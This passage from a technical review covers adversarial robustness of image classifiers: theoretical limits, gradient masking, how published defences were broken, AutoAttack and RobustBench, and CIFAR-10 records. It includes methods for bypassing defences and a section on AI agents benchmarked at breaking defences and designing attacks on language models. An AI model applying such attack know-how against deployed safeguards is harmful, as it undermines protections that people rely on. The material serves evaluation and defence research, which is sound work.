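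Schmidt and colleagues also analysed a task whose features take only the values +1 and −1. Linear classifiers again need far more data to become robust, but rounding each feature first removes the need for extra data, much as in Nakkiran's example. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, and adding a rounding step to an ordinary MNIST network made it nearly as robust as the best defences of the time at a perturbation budget of 0.1. This shortcut isn't available for CIFAR-10, where Schmidt and colleagues found robust accuracy close to 100% on the training images but only 47% on the test images, a gap like the one Yang and colleagues later measured. The gap suggests a shortage of data, but the theorem does not prove that this is the cause.

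The extra examples do not need labels. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) studied the same Gaussian task with just enough labelled examples to train an ordinary classifier that may misclassify up to a third of clean inputs. They used this classifier to label a much larger unlabelled set, then averaged that set as before. Wrong labels weaken the signal in the average, but the noise keeps shrinking as the set grows, so the weights still point in the right direction. Their bound on the number of unlabelled inputs is 72 times their bound for labelled ones, and this factor does not grow with d. If only half of the unlabelled inputs belong to the task, the method needs about four times as many in total.

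Carmon and colleagues then added 500,000 unlabelled images to the CIFAR-10 training set. Their network reached 62.5% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 89.7% clean accuracy. An earlier network, trained by a similar method on the labelled images alone, reached 55.4% and 84.9%. So more data can improve both accuracies at once, but ordinary training on the same expanded set, with the same guessed labels, gave higher clean accuracy (96.4%) and no robustness. Later defences get much of their extra data from image generators.

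### Model size

A robust model may also have to be large. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measured how smooth a model f is by its Lipschitz constant, Lip(f), the largest ratio between a change in the output and the L2 size of the input change that causes it. Suppose there are n training examples with d values each, and the labels contain random noise of variance σ² that no function of the input could predict. If a model with p parameters brings its mean squared training error below σ² by at least γ, then with high probability

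$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where the sign ≳ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. A model with about n parameters can fit the data, but its Lipschitz constant must then be at least of order √d. Keeping that constant small takes about nd parameters.

The proof is a counting argument for labels that are randomly +1 or −1. The theorem assumes isoperimetry, a form of the concentration described in the last section, so a function with Lipschitz constant L takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. One such function therefore has at most about an exp(−nd/L²) chance of fitting all n labels. A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. There is a reasonable chance that one of them fits only if p is at least about nd/L², which means L must be at least about √(nd/p).

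CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 pixel values each, so nd is about 150 million parameters. The number of pixel values probably overstates the relevant dimension, though, since photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible pictures. Bubeck and Sellke noted that for data on some curved surfaces, the law holds with the dimension of the surface in place of d. They cited estimates of this effective dimension of slightly more than 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. If CIFAR-10 had an effective dimension of 40, it would need only 2 million parameters.

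The ImageNet calculation depends heavily on the effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke assumed one about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values and calculated that a robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robust ImageNet networks at the time had 100 million to a billion, so they suggested that good robust models might not exist yet because networks were too small. With the published estimate of 40, the same formula gives 560 million, within the range of those networks. Bubeck and Sellke argued for a larger value because data confined to a small region behave as if they had more dimensions, but they also called the comparison highly speculative. Researchers have since measured the effect of size directly by fitting scaling laws.

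The law covers only models whose training error is below the noise level in the labels, so stopping training earlier may avoid it. A large model is also not automatically a good one. To show that about nd parameters are enough, Bubeck and Sellke built a function with a smooth bump of the right height at each training input. This function is smooth and fits the data, but it is useless far from the training inputs because it is zero there. The theorem relates model size to training error and smoothness, and they left open how it connects to robust accuracy on new inputs.

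Later work has weakened and extended the law. According to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), about n parameters may be enough on general distributions. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) gives a version for classifiers, which again need about nd parameters to combine low training error with stable predictions. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes an extension from squared error to common classification losses.

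Robustness on new inputs can require far more parameters than robustness on the training set. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, proved that about nd parameters are enough for a standard network to be robust on n well-separated training inputs of dimension d. They also showed that the number needed for robust accuracy on the whole distribution can grow exponentially with d, even if a flat boundary separates the classes and the attacker can change inputs only slightly.

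Their construction resembles Nakkiran's second example, with a grid in place of the string of bits. The first d − 1 values give a position on the grid, and the last value is slightly above one half for one class and slightly below it for the other. Once an attacker erases that small difference, only the position indicates the class. The construction assigns classes to positions arbitrarily, so a robust classifier must in effect store a table listing the class for every position. If each of the first d − 1 values has ten possible settings and d = 100, the table has 10^99 entries.

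This is very much a worst case, because an arbitrary table lacks the regularities in the shapes and textures of cats. Li and colleagues also found that when inputs lie on a surface of k dimensions, the required size is exponential in roughly k instead of d. That is much better, but the result assumes that the attacker moves only along the surface, and most changes to pixels leave it. They conjectured that networks of practical size cannot represent robust classifiers of real data. The theorem shows that this is possible, but its grid is weak evidence that photographs require such large networks.

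### Computation

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn proved a fairly general upper bound on the amount of data needed. If a learner knows that its task is one of N possibilities, each with a robust classifier, then a number of examples proportional to log N is enough. The learner tries the robust classifier for every possible task and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors under attack on the training data. In the simple Gaussian case above, the unknown directions of the features allow 2^d possible tasks, so the number of examples needed is at most proportional to d. They took this bound as evidence that data is not the main obstacle. However, the method is impractical when d is in the thousands, because the learner would have to try 2^d classifiers.

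They then built a task for which there seems to be no practical way to learn a robust classifier. It starts from Gaussian noise in d dimensions and a randomly chosen subspace of fewer dimensions. The two classes have well-separated distributions within the subspace, but both distributions match the average, the variance and many finer statistics of Gaussian noise. Anyone who knows the subspace can classify the inputs robustly, but that part of the data looks like Gaussian noise to everyone else. A simple linear rule classifies clean inputs but fails when the inputs change slightly.

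The proof covers algorithms that use the training data only through approximate averages of quantities they choose, including gradient descent, the basis of nearly all neural network training. Any such algorithm needs exponentially many averages in d to learn the task robustly, even if each average is exponentially precise. The proof does not cover some other methods, such as copying the label of the nearest training example, though Bubeck and colleagues expected that one to fail too. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) later based a similar result on a standard cryptographic assumption instead. In its task, the best classifier tolerates changes about as large as the inputs, yet learning it is computationally hard.

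Such tasks are deliberately unnatural. Tramèr pointed out in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) that if human vision resists small changes to photographs, then some efficient natural process achieves robustness on them. This is a good reason to think that a robust classifier of photographs can run with a reasonable amount of computation, but a weaker reason to think that training can find one efficiently, since evolution had a very long time to shape human vision.

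### Predictors outside the original class

Adversarial training picks one network from the set that an architecture can represent. For some sets of classifiers, picking a single member is a mistake however much data the learner has. The VC dimension of a set, v, is the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. In ordinary learning, a number of examples roughly proportional to v is enough, and the learner can choose a classifier with the fewest training errors. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, showed that this method can fail completely under attack, even when v is 1.

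Their counterexample uses many inputs that lie far apart and whose correct answer is always +1. Every classifier in the set answers +1 almost everywhere, but each makes a few isolated errors that no other classifier in the set makes. These errors lie within the attacker's reach of some of the inputs. The training examples rule out classifiers with errors near those examples but give no information about errors near other inputs. For any number of training examples, there is a set of this kind on which every method that picks one member has a robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though some member is perfectly robust.

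A majority vote among any three of the classifiers solves the problem, because at most one classifier is wrong at any point. Montasser and colleagues proved that voting works for every set of classifiers with finite VC dimension v, but their bound on the number of examples needed could be exponential in v.

Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, reduced the number of training examples needed to one proportional to v. The method draws many random samples from the training data, trains a classifier for robustness on each, and takes a majority vote. It works because no single change to an input fools most of the classifiers, even if each can be fooled by some change. Three training runs are enough in ordinary learning, but here the number depends on a quantity related to v, the dual VC dimension. The dual VC dimension equals v for linear classifiers,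 but it is 2,047 for some sets of classifiers with v = 10. Montasser proved that on such sets the method can fail with fewer runs, regardless of the amount of data.

This removes one theoretical obstacle, but the guarantee does not apply to current image classifiers. It assumes that each run finds the lowest possible robust training error, which PGD only approximates. A network with millions of parameters can also have a VC dimension in the millions, so 50,000 training images are far too few for the bound to guarantee anything.

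### Arbitrary test inputs, with permission to abstain

A learner can do more if it sees the attacked test inputs, without their labels, before it answers. *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (2021) gives guarantees here even when the attacker also perturbs the training inputs. The learner looks for a classifier that labels the training data correctly and whose label doesn't change within the attacker's reach of any training or test input. Each original test input lies within that reach of its attacked version, so both get the same label.

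Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, went further and let the attacker replace test inputs with anything. An ordinary classifier has no defence against this, because it has no basis for labelling inputs unlike its training data, and an attacker who finds one mistake can fill the test set with copies of it. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore let the learner see the whole unlabelled test set and then abstain on some inputs.

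The learner trains a classifier h on n labelled examples. The attacker, who knows h, the training data and the algorithm, can change any of n fresh test inputs in any way. An algorithm called Rejectron then searches the set that h was chosen from for a classifier that agrees with h on all the training inputs but disagrees with it on many test inputs. It abstains wherever the two disagree and repeats the search on the remaining inputs, until no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a small share τ of the test set. The remaining errors of h then also make up at most τ of the test set, because otherwise the true labelling rule would be such a classifier and the search would continue. Rejectron never rejects a training input, so it seldom rejects new inputs from the same source.

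Assume that the true rule belongs to a set with VC dimension v. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron misclassifies at most a share τ of the attacked test set, and it would abstain on at most a share τ of the original test inputs, where

$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{2v}{n}\log_2 2n} \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

The formula does not include a perturbation budget. With v = 10, n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, τ is about 8%. Reducing it to 1% takes about 4.6 million labelled examples and as many test inputs. Halving the error takes roughly four times as much data, compared with about twice as much in ordinary learning. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this slower rate on every task, though easier tasks may allow a faster one.

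Besides the data, the system must receive its test inputs in batches or be able to revise its answers later. There is no useful limit on how many altered inputs it rejects, so an attacker who alters 30% of the test set may cause it to abstain on all the altered inputs. This may be acceptable for a filter that passes suspicious images to a human reviewer, but not for a system that must always act. The guarantee also weakens if no classifier in the set is perfect. If the best one errs on a share η of inputs, the combined share of errors and rejections can be of order √η, so 1% could become about 10%. Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated the method by training a classifier on lower-case handwritten letters and mixing capitals into the test set. A variant of Rejectron rejected mostly capitals and was accurate on the letters it accepted.

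Rejectron also relies on a routine that finds the best classifier in the set, which is a hard problem for many sets. Researchers have recently looked for faster methods under the name PQ learning, where P is the training distribution and Q is the test distribution. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes a series of efficient algorithms that make assumptions only about the training distribution, and extends the approach to agents that learn by imitation. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) fits a polynomial to the training data and then filters the test inputs. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) divides the input space into regions and runs a simpler learner on each.

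### Detecting attacks instead of classifying them

Tramèr proved that abstaining on adversarial images within a fixed budget is not much easier than classifying them correctly. Suppose a detector labels clean images correctly and, for every change up to ε, either gives the right label or rejects the image. Such a detector can be turned into a classifier that is robust to changes up to ε/2. If the detector rejects an image, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and uses that label. The search always succeeds, because the clean original is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any image that the search finds is within ε of the original, so its label is correct. Similarly, a code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

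Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a detector for ε if it rejects every image that lies within ε/2 of one it labels differently. However, this detector also rejects some clean images, so its clean accuracy is only the classifier's robust accuracy. The first construction also implies that any trade-off that applies to all classifiers at one budget, such as the one Tsipras and colleagues proved, applies to all detectors at twice that budget.

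Tramèr used the result to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector reportedly had 75% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a budget of 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Such claims could be true, but they are a strong reason to suspect that the attacks used to test the detectors were too weak.

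The searches in these constructions are far too slow to run on real networks, so a practical detector could still exist where a practical classifier does not. The equivalence may also fail outside classification. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) points out that a defender who can classify attacked inputs correctly can also find a model's errors by comparing answers. In generative tasks, two different answers may both be right, so a disagreement does not prove that the model made an error. A defender may therefore be able to answer attacked inputs correctly without being able to detect them.

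Rejectron is consistent with Tramèr's result because the reduction applies to a fixed detector that classifies each input separately, whereas Rejectron selects where to abstain only after receiving the attacker's whole test set. Rejectron's guarantee does not cover an attacker who can respond to that selection with new inputs.

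## How robustness claims are tested, and why many failed

Most robustness claims are tested with attacks rather than proved, so they give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) points out that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, showed that reported robust accuracy can be far too high. One CIFAR-10 defence averaged the predictions of several networks trained to disagree about the wrong classes. Its developers attacked it with ten steps of PGD and similar methods and reported 48% robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.01. Stronger attacks on the same defence lowered that figure. Tripling the step size reduced it to 26%, taking 50 steps reduced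 it to 20%, and taking 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Using three random starting points per image reduced it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a distant misclassified image and moves towards the original, reduced it to 5%, and repeating that attack reduced it to 0%.

### How a defence can hide its gradient

Extra steps do not help if the gradient gives no useful direction. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it can happen without any gain in robustness. Croce and Hein (2020) give a simple example in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes no decision, so the classifier is as robust as before. But the standard attack uses the cross-entropy loss, which depends on exponentials of the scores.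 If the correct class leads another by 3, the other class is e⁻³, or about 5%, as probable. After the multiplication, that ratio is e⁻³⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹³⁰, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient becomes zero too, and PGD stays where it started. One published CIFAR-10 network with this problem had 79.7% accuracy against an attack using the cross-entropy loss, but 41.2% against the same attack using a loss unaffected by the scale of the scores.

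*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) identifies three features of defences that mask gradients and describes ways to bypass each.

Some defences include a step function. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns a pixel value of 0.66 into the string 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually doesn't change the string, so the gradient is zero. To get around this, the attacker runs the real defence forwards but computes the gradient as if the step were a smooth function of similar shape.

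Other defences use randomness, for example by resizing and padding each image by random amounts before classifying it. The gradient for one random draw is then a poor guide to the next. To get around this, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws.

A third group of defenses cleans the image with a long computation, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control as it passes back through the steps. The attacker can again substitute a simpler function for the cleaning when computing the gradient, or search only among images that the cleaning leaves unchanged.

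Signs of masking often appear in the defenders' own results. A many-step attack should beat a single-step one, and an attacker who knows the model should beat one who does not. If the attacker is allowed to replace the whole picture, accuracy should fall to zero. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a paper on attacks in voting, one network still had 16% accuracy under such an attack, which the paper attributes to masking. *Auto-ART* (2026) automates such checks and runs them before the attacks.

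### The re-tests of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues applied their methods to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were claimed to resist attackers with full knowledge of the model, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers' attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, and the tests did not disprove their claimed robustness.

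Defenders responded by testing more carefully. The share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences, and each performed substantially worse than claimed. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different strategies rather than for having failed. Still, the sample can't show how often defences fail in general.

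The table shows some of the results for CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8/255.

| Defence | Year of re-test | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| Several networks combined through an error-correcting code | 2020 | 57% | under 5% |
| k-winners-take-all plus adversarial training | 2020 | 50% | 0.16% |
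| ME-Net, which drops random pixels and reconstructs them, plus adversarial training | 2020 | 50% | 32% |
| Mixup inference, which blends each input with other images | 2020 | about 57% | 44% |

K-winners-take-all is designed to mask gradients. Each layer keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image makes the scores jump. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image.

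Mixup inference added almost nothing, since the same network scored 42.5% without it. Three of the other defences did worse than adversarial training alone, which kept 47% accuracy in the 2018 re-test. This is probably because masking also weakened the attack used in training, so their networks never saw strong adversarial examples.

The mistakes were sometimes subtle. One of the thirteen defences trained a separate detector for each class, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand their attacks. Its developers had tested it with an attack that raised the highest score among the wrong detectors. But an attack can do that by raising every detector's score equally, including the right one's, which leaves the model's answer unchanged. Targeting each wrong class in turn cut robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

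### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences they tested, and that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A fixed test can still catch the more common mistakes, and Croce and Hein designed one, AutoAttack, as a minimum test for any new defence. It runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images for which the earlier attacks failed.

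It begins with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, so nobody has to choose a step size. This run uses the cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD then runs again with a loss that rescaling cannot affect. If z_y is the score of the correct class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores, the basic form of this loss is

$$-\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

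Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies the loss's numerator and denominator equally, so the loss stays the same. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that targets up to nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted label. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes, with up to 5,000 queries per image, and keeps those that help.

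Testing with several attacks matters because a model can do well against one and fail against another, as did a CIFAR-10 network that had 89.5% accuracy against the first attack and 0% against the second. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the developers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight of those. Some adversarially trained networks lost much less. For example, the one that Carmon and colleagues trained with extra unlabelled images fell from 62.5% to 59.5%.

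RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and also lists any lower accuracy measured under another attack. In 2026 Bunzel still described it as the most widely used benchmark of its kind. It accepts only models that have usable gradients, contain no randomness and run no optimisation loop while classifying, because Croce and colleagues knew of no standard test that works reliably on other models. Developers must also publish a paper and normally supply the trained model.

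AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, because an attack that doesn't use gradients should find few adversarial examples that they missed. A k-winners-take-all network prompted this rule. Its developers reported 52.4% accuracy under attack, but AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%, and running Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one reduced it to 7.4%.

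### The case of "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A more recent defence, from *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024), shows what can happen outside those rules. It was inspired by the eye, which sees an object through constant small movements and at varying sharpness. The network receives each picture at four resolutions at once, from 32 pixels across down to 4, with random noise and small random shifts.

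They also noticed that when an attack makes a network classify a dog as a car, the network's intermediate layers still mostly represent a dog. They therefore took a separate prediction from each of several layers and combined the predictions with a rule called CrossMax. The rule subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts from each class's scores the highest score any layer gives that class. Each class's final score is a high-ranking value among the results but not the top one (the released code uses the third highest), so a single confidently wrong layer cannot decide the answer.

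Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without any adversarial training. Light adversarial training raised this to about 78% and 51%, which would have beaten the best previous results by 5 and 9 points. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was above 90%, higher than for most robust models. The robustness also looked real because attacks on the network often produced changes that people could recognise, such as cat-like features in a picture pushed towards "cat", as attacks on earlier robust models had.

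Later that year, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues trained the network with the released code and attacked it in stages (*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, 2024).

| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers, results transferred to the real network | 32.6% | 22.2% |
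| As above, with gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| As above, with more averaging, tuned steps and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Better of this and a second adaptive attack for each image | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The evaluation used only 100 images per dataset, so each figure could be off by several points, but the drop is far larger than that. CrossMax had been masking the gradient. When the attack replaced CrossMax with a plain average, it found images that also fooled the unmodified network.

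An existing check would have exposed the problem. Evaluators retrain the model's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then run the defenders' own attack, which should find one every time. Here it succeeded in only 60% of cases, so it was too weak to support the robustness claim. Recognisable changes to the images were poor evidence of robustness.

The first version of the re-test also had an error. It ran the attack in several stages and measured each stage's change from the previous stage's result instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach ten times the limit. Fort found the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected version. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program. They could not test the larger models behind the 72% and 78% claims because neither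 the models nor their training code had been released. Those claims have not been directly refuted, but they rest on the same AutoAttack test that failed here.

Zhang and colleagues wrote that all unproved defences of this kind have been broken except those based on adversarial training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the same cycle of defences being proposed and then broken, and says that no current defence satisfactorily combines scale, proof and practical robustness.

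### Attacks written by AI agents

Zhang and colleagues needed no new techniques, and described breaking a defence as mainly applying known ones rigorously. That makes it a natural job for AI agents. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested how well language-model agents could break defences.

In an earlier version of their paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) describe starting with 612,495 preprints from the previous ten years and using automatic filters to find 1,652 that might describe a defence. They narrowed these by hand to 211 sufficiently different defences with public code. Most of the code would not run after a few hours' work, usually because it needed outdated software or lacked instructions. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 known defences that Google had rewritten for a self-study course to make them easy to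 analyse. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and breaks the defence if it brings robust accuracy below half of clean accuracy.

In the version published in July 2025, the best ensemble of agents broke 37% of the real implementations and 87% of the textbook ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on its own broke 30% and 79%. Much of the difficulty came from the software. In the earlier version, from March 2025, the best agent on real code got 31 of the 51 defences into a usable form, computed gradients for 22 and broke 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the programming library TensorFlow.

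These scores come from 2025 models and probably understate what agents can do now. *Claudini* (2026) reports that an AI agent designed attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, mostly by recombining their ideas.

A defence that survives only because an agent could not run its code has gained no support. Athalye and colleagues noted that an attacker needs only one method that works, whereas a defender must show that none can. One valid adversarial image proves that a model is not robust on that image, and enough of them permanently refute a claimed accuracy. Failed attacks provide some evidence of robustness if they are strong and varied. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has faced years of such attacks. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 44.0%, and the best three attacks on a public leaderboard for the network came within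 0.07 percentage points of one another. Its true robust accuracy is probably not far below 44%, but no number of further failed attacks could prove that.

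## Adversarial training of image classifiers: robustness gained and accuracy lost

Adversarial training has held up under adaptive attacks. Since 2017, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has risen from 44.0% to 75.0%, and the clean accuracy of the same networks has risen from 87.1% to 95.8%. The best undefended model still has higher clean accuracy, at 99.5%.

### The TRADES loss

A network can fail on an attacked image for two reasons. It may have misclassified the original photograph anyway, or it may have classified the original correctly and changed its answer under attack. A training method from 2019 called TRADES treats these failures separately. As Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, explain, it splits robust error into natural error and boundary error:

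$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

Natural error is the share of clean images that the network gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attacker could alter to make it answer differently. The network of Mądry and colleagues has a natural error of 12.9% and a boundary error of 43.1%, compared with 5.2% and 94.8% for an ordinary network with no robustness.

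The TRADES loss has one term for each kind of error:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,L(\theta,x,y) \;+\; \beta \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the classes, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two such lists differ. The first term penalizes wrong answers on the clean image, and the second penalizes changes in the network's output within the perturbation budget. The second term doesn't use the correct label, so it also works on images without labels. The weight β (beta) sets the balance between the two terms, and β = 0 gives ordinary training.

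Suppose one network assigns a 90% probability to the correct label for a picture of a cat, but only 40% after the worst allowed change to the picture. Another assigns 70% before the change and 60% after. With two classes, the first network has a clean loss of 0.11 and a divergence of 0.55, and the second has 0.36 and 0.02. The total loss is the clean loss plus β times the divergence, so the first network has the lower total at β = 0.2 (0.22 against 0.36), but the second does at β = 3 (0.42 against 1.76). A high β favours a network that is less confident on clean images but whose predictions change less under attack.

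On the RobustBench leaderboard, TRADES has 84.9% clean and 53.1% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy is nine points higher than that of Mądry and colleagues' entry with the same architecture, but most of that advantage probably comes from training details other than the method itself. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained one architecture with plain PGD training and with TRADES, and kept the best checkpoint from each run. PGD training reached 87.5% clean and 51.0% robust accuracy, and TRADES reached 85.4% and 51.9%. In this comparison, TRADES gave up about two points of clean accuracy for about one point of robust accuracy.

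β doesn't always trade one accuracy for the other, either. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied it while training a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and learns which patches bear on each other. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1%, and robust accuracy also slipped, from 71.2% to 70.7%. In that range the lost clean accuracy bought nothing. The trade has to appear somewhere below 2, since β = 0 leaves no robustness at all.

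### Larger networks, averaged weights and synthetic images

Most of the robust CIFAR-10 networks are WideResNets, convolutional networks named for their depth and width. WideResNet-70-16, for example, has 70 layers, each 16 times as wide as in the basic design. In 2021 Sven Gowal and colleagues trained three networks of different sizes on the same 100 million synthetic images, and greater size mainly improved robustness. On RobustBench, the smallest network, with about 11 million parameters, has 87.4% clean and 58.5% robust accuracy. A WideResNet-28-10, with about 36 million, has 87.5% and 63.4%, and a WideResNet-70-16, with about 267 million, has 88.7% and 66.1%.

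Weight averaging takes much less computation. The trainer keeps a second copy of the network and, after each training step, sets every weight in the copy to 0.999 times its old value plus 0.001 times the current weight in the original. The copy therefore holds a running average of the weights over roughly the last thousand steps, and the trainer uses it as the final model. Wang and Liu list 83.5% clean and 49.9% robust accuracy for a small network trained with PGD and averaging. A slightly different network of about the same size, trained without averaging, had 82.9% and 46.7%.

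Synthetic images have made the largest difference. They come from diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images in training, drawing on a pool of 50 million. To save computation, they measured robustness with 40 steps of PGD instead of AutoAttack.

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
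|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

The network in the last row never trained on a real photograph. This is odd because the generator learned from the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so it adds no outside photographs. A likely explanation is that adversarial training on 50,000 images overfits badly, as it did for Yang and colleagues. A network that sees tens of millions of different pictures can't memorise them and has to learn patterns that also apply to new images. Vision transformers overfit especially easily, which may be why the result in the first row is so poor.

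Wu and colleagues then increased both model size and training time. Their smaller transformer reached 94.4% clean accuracy and 71.3% robust accuracy after 2,000 epochs. A transformer about three times as large reached 95.8% clean accuracy and 75.0% robust accuracy after 10,000 epochs.

### The CIFAR-10 record since 2017

In 2020 Gowal and colleagues set the record with a WideResNet-70-16 and extra unlabelled photographs. Zekai Wang and colleagues passed it in 2023 with 50 million images from a better diffusion model, and Shengyun Peng and colleagues then adjusted the design of the network. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to choose their training set-up and used 300 million synthetic images. The table gives the lowest robust accuracy that RobustBench lists for each model, except in the last row, which gives Wu and colleagues' own AutoAttack results.

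| Year | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | Zekai Wang and colleagues | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
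| 2025 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Between the first row and the 2024 row, natural error and boundary error both roughly halved, from 12.9% to 6.3% and from 43.1% to 20.0% respectively. RobustBench has no entries newer than 2024, and Bartoldson and colleagues still hold first place.

Many papers give the record as 75.28%, the AutoAttack score of a 2024 defence called MeanSparse. Sajjad Amini and colleagues added a step to already trained robust networks. The step resets internal values to their average when they are close to it. They reasoned that small variations around the average carry little useful information but much of the attack. The step also masks the gradient, and an attack that replaces the step with a smooth approximation fools the networks more often than AutoAttack does.

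| MeanSparse added to | Original network | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues (CIFAR-10) | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Peng and colleagues (CIFAR-10) | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Zekai Wang and colleagues (CIFAR-100) | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases on RobustBench and its CIFAR-100 leaderboard, the modified network scores lower than the original. The original networks' scores are themselves only upper estimates, so this doesn't prove that MeanSparse does harm, but there is no longer evidence that it helps.

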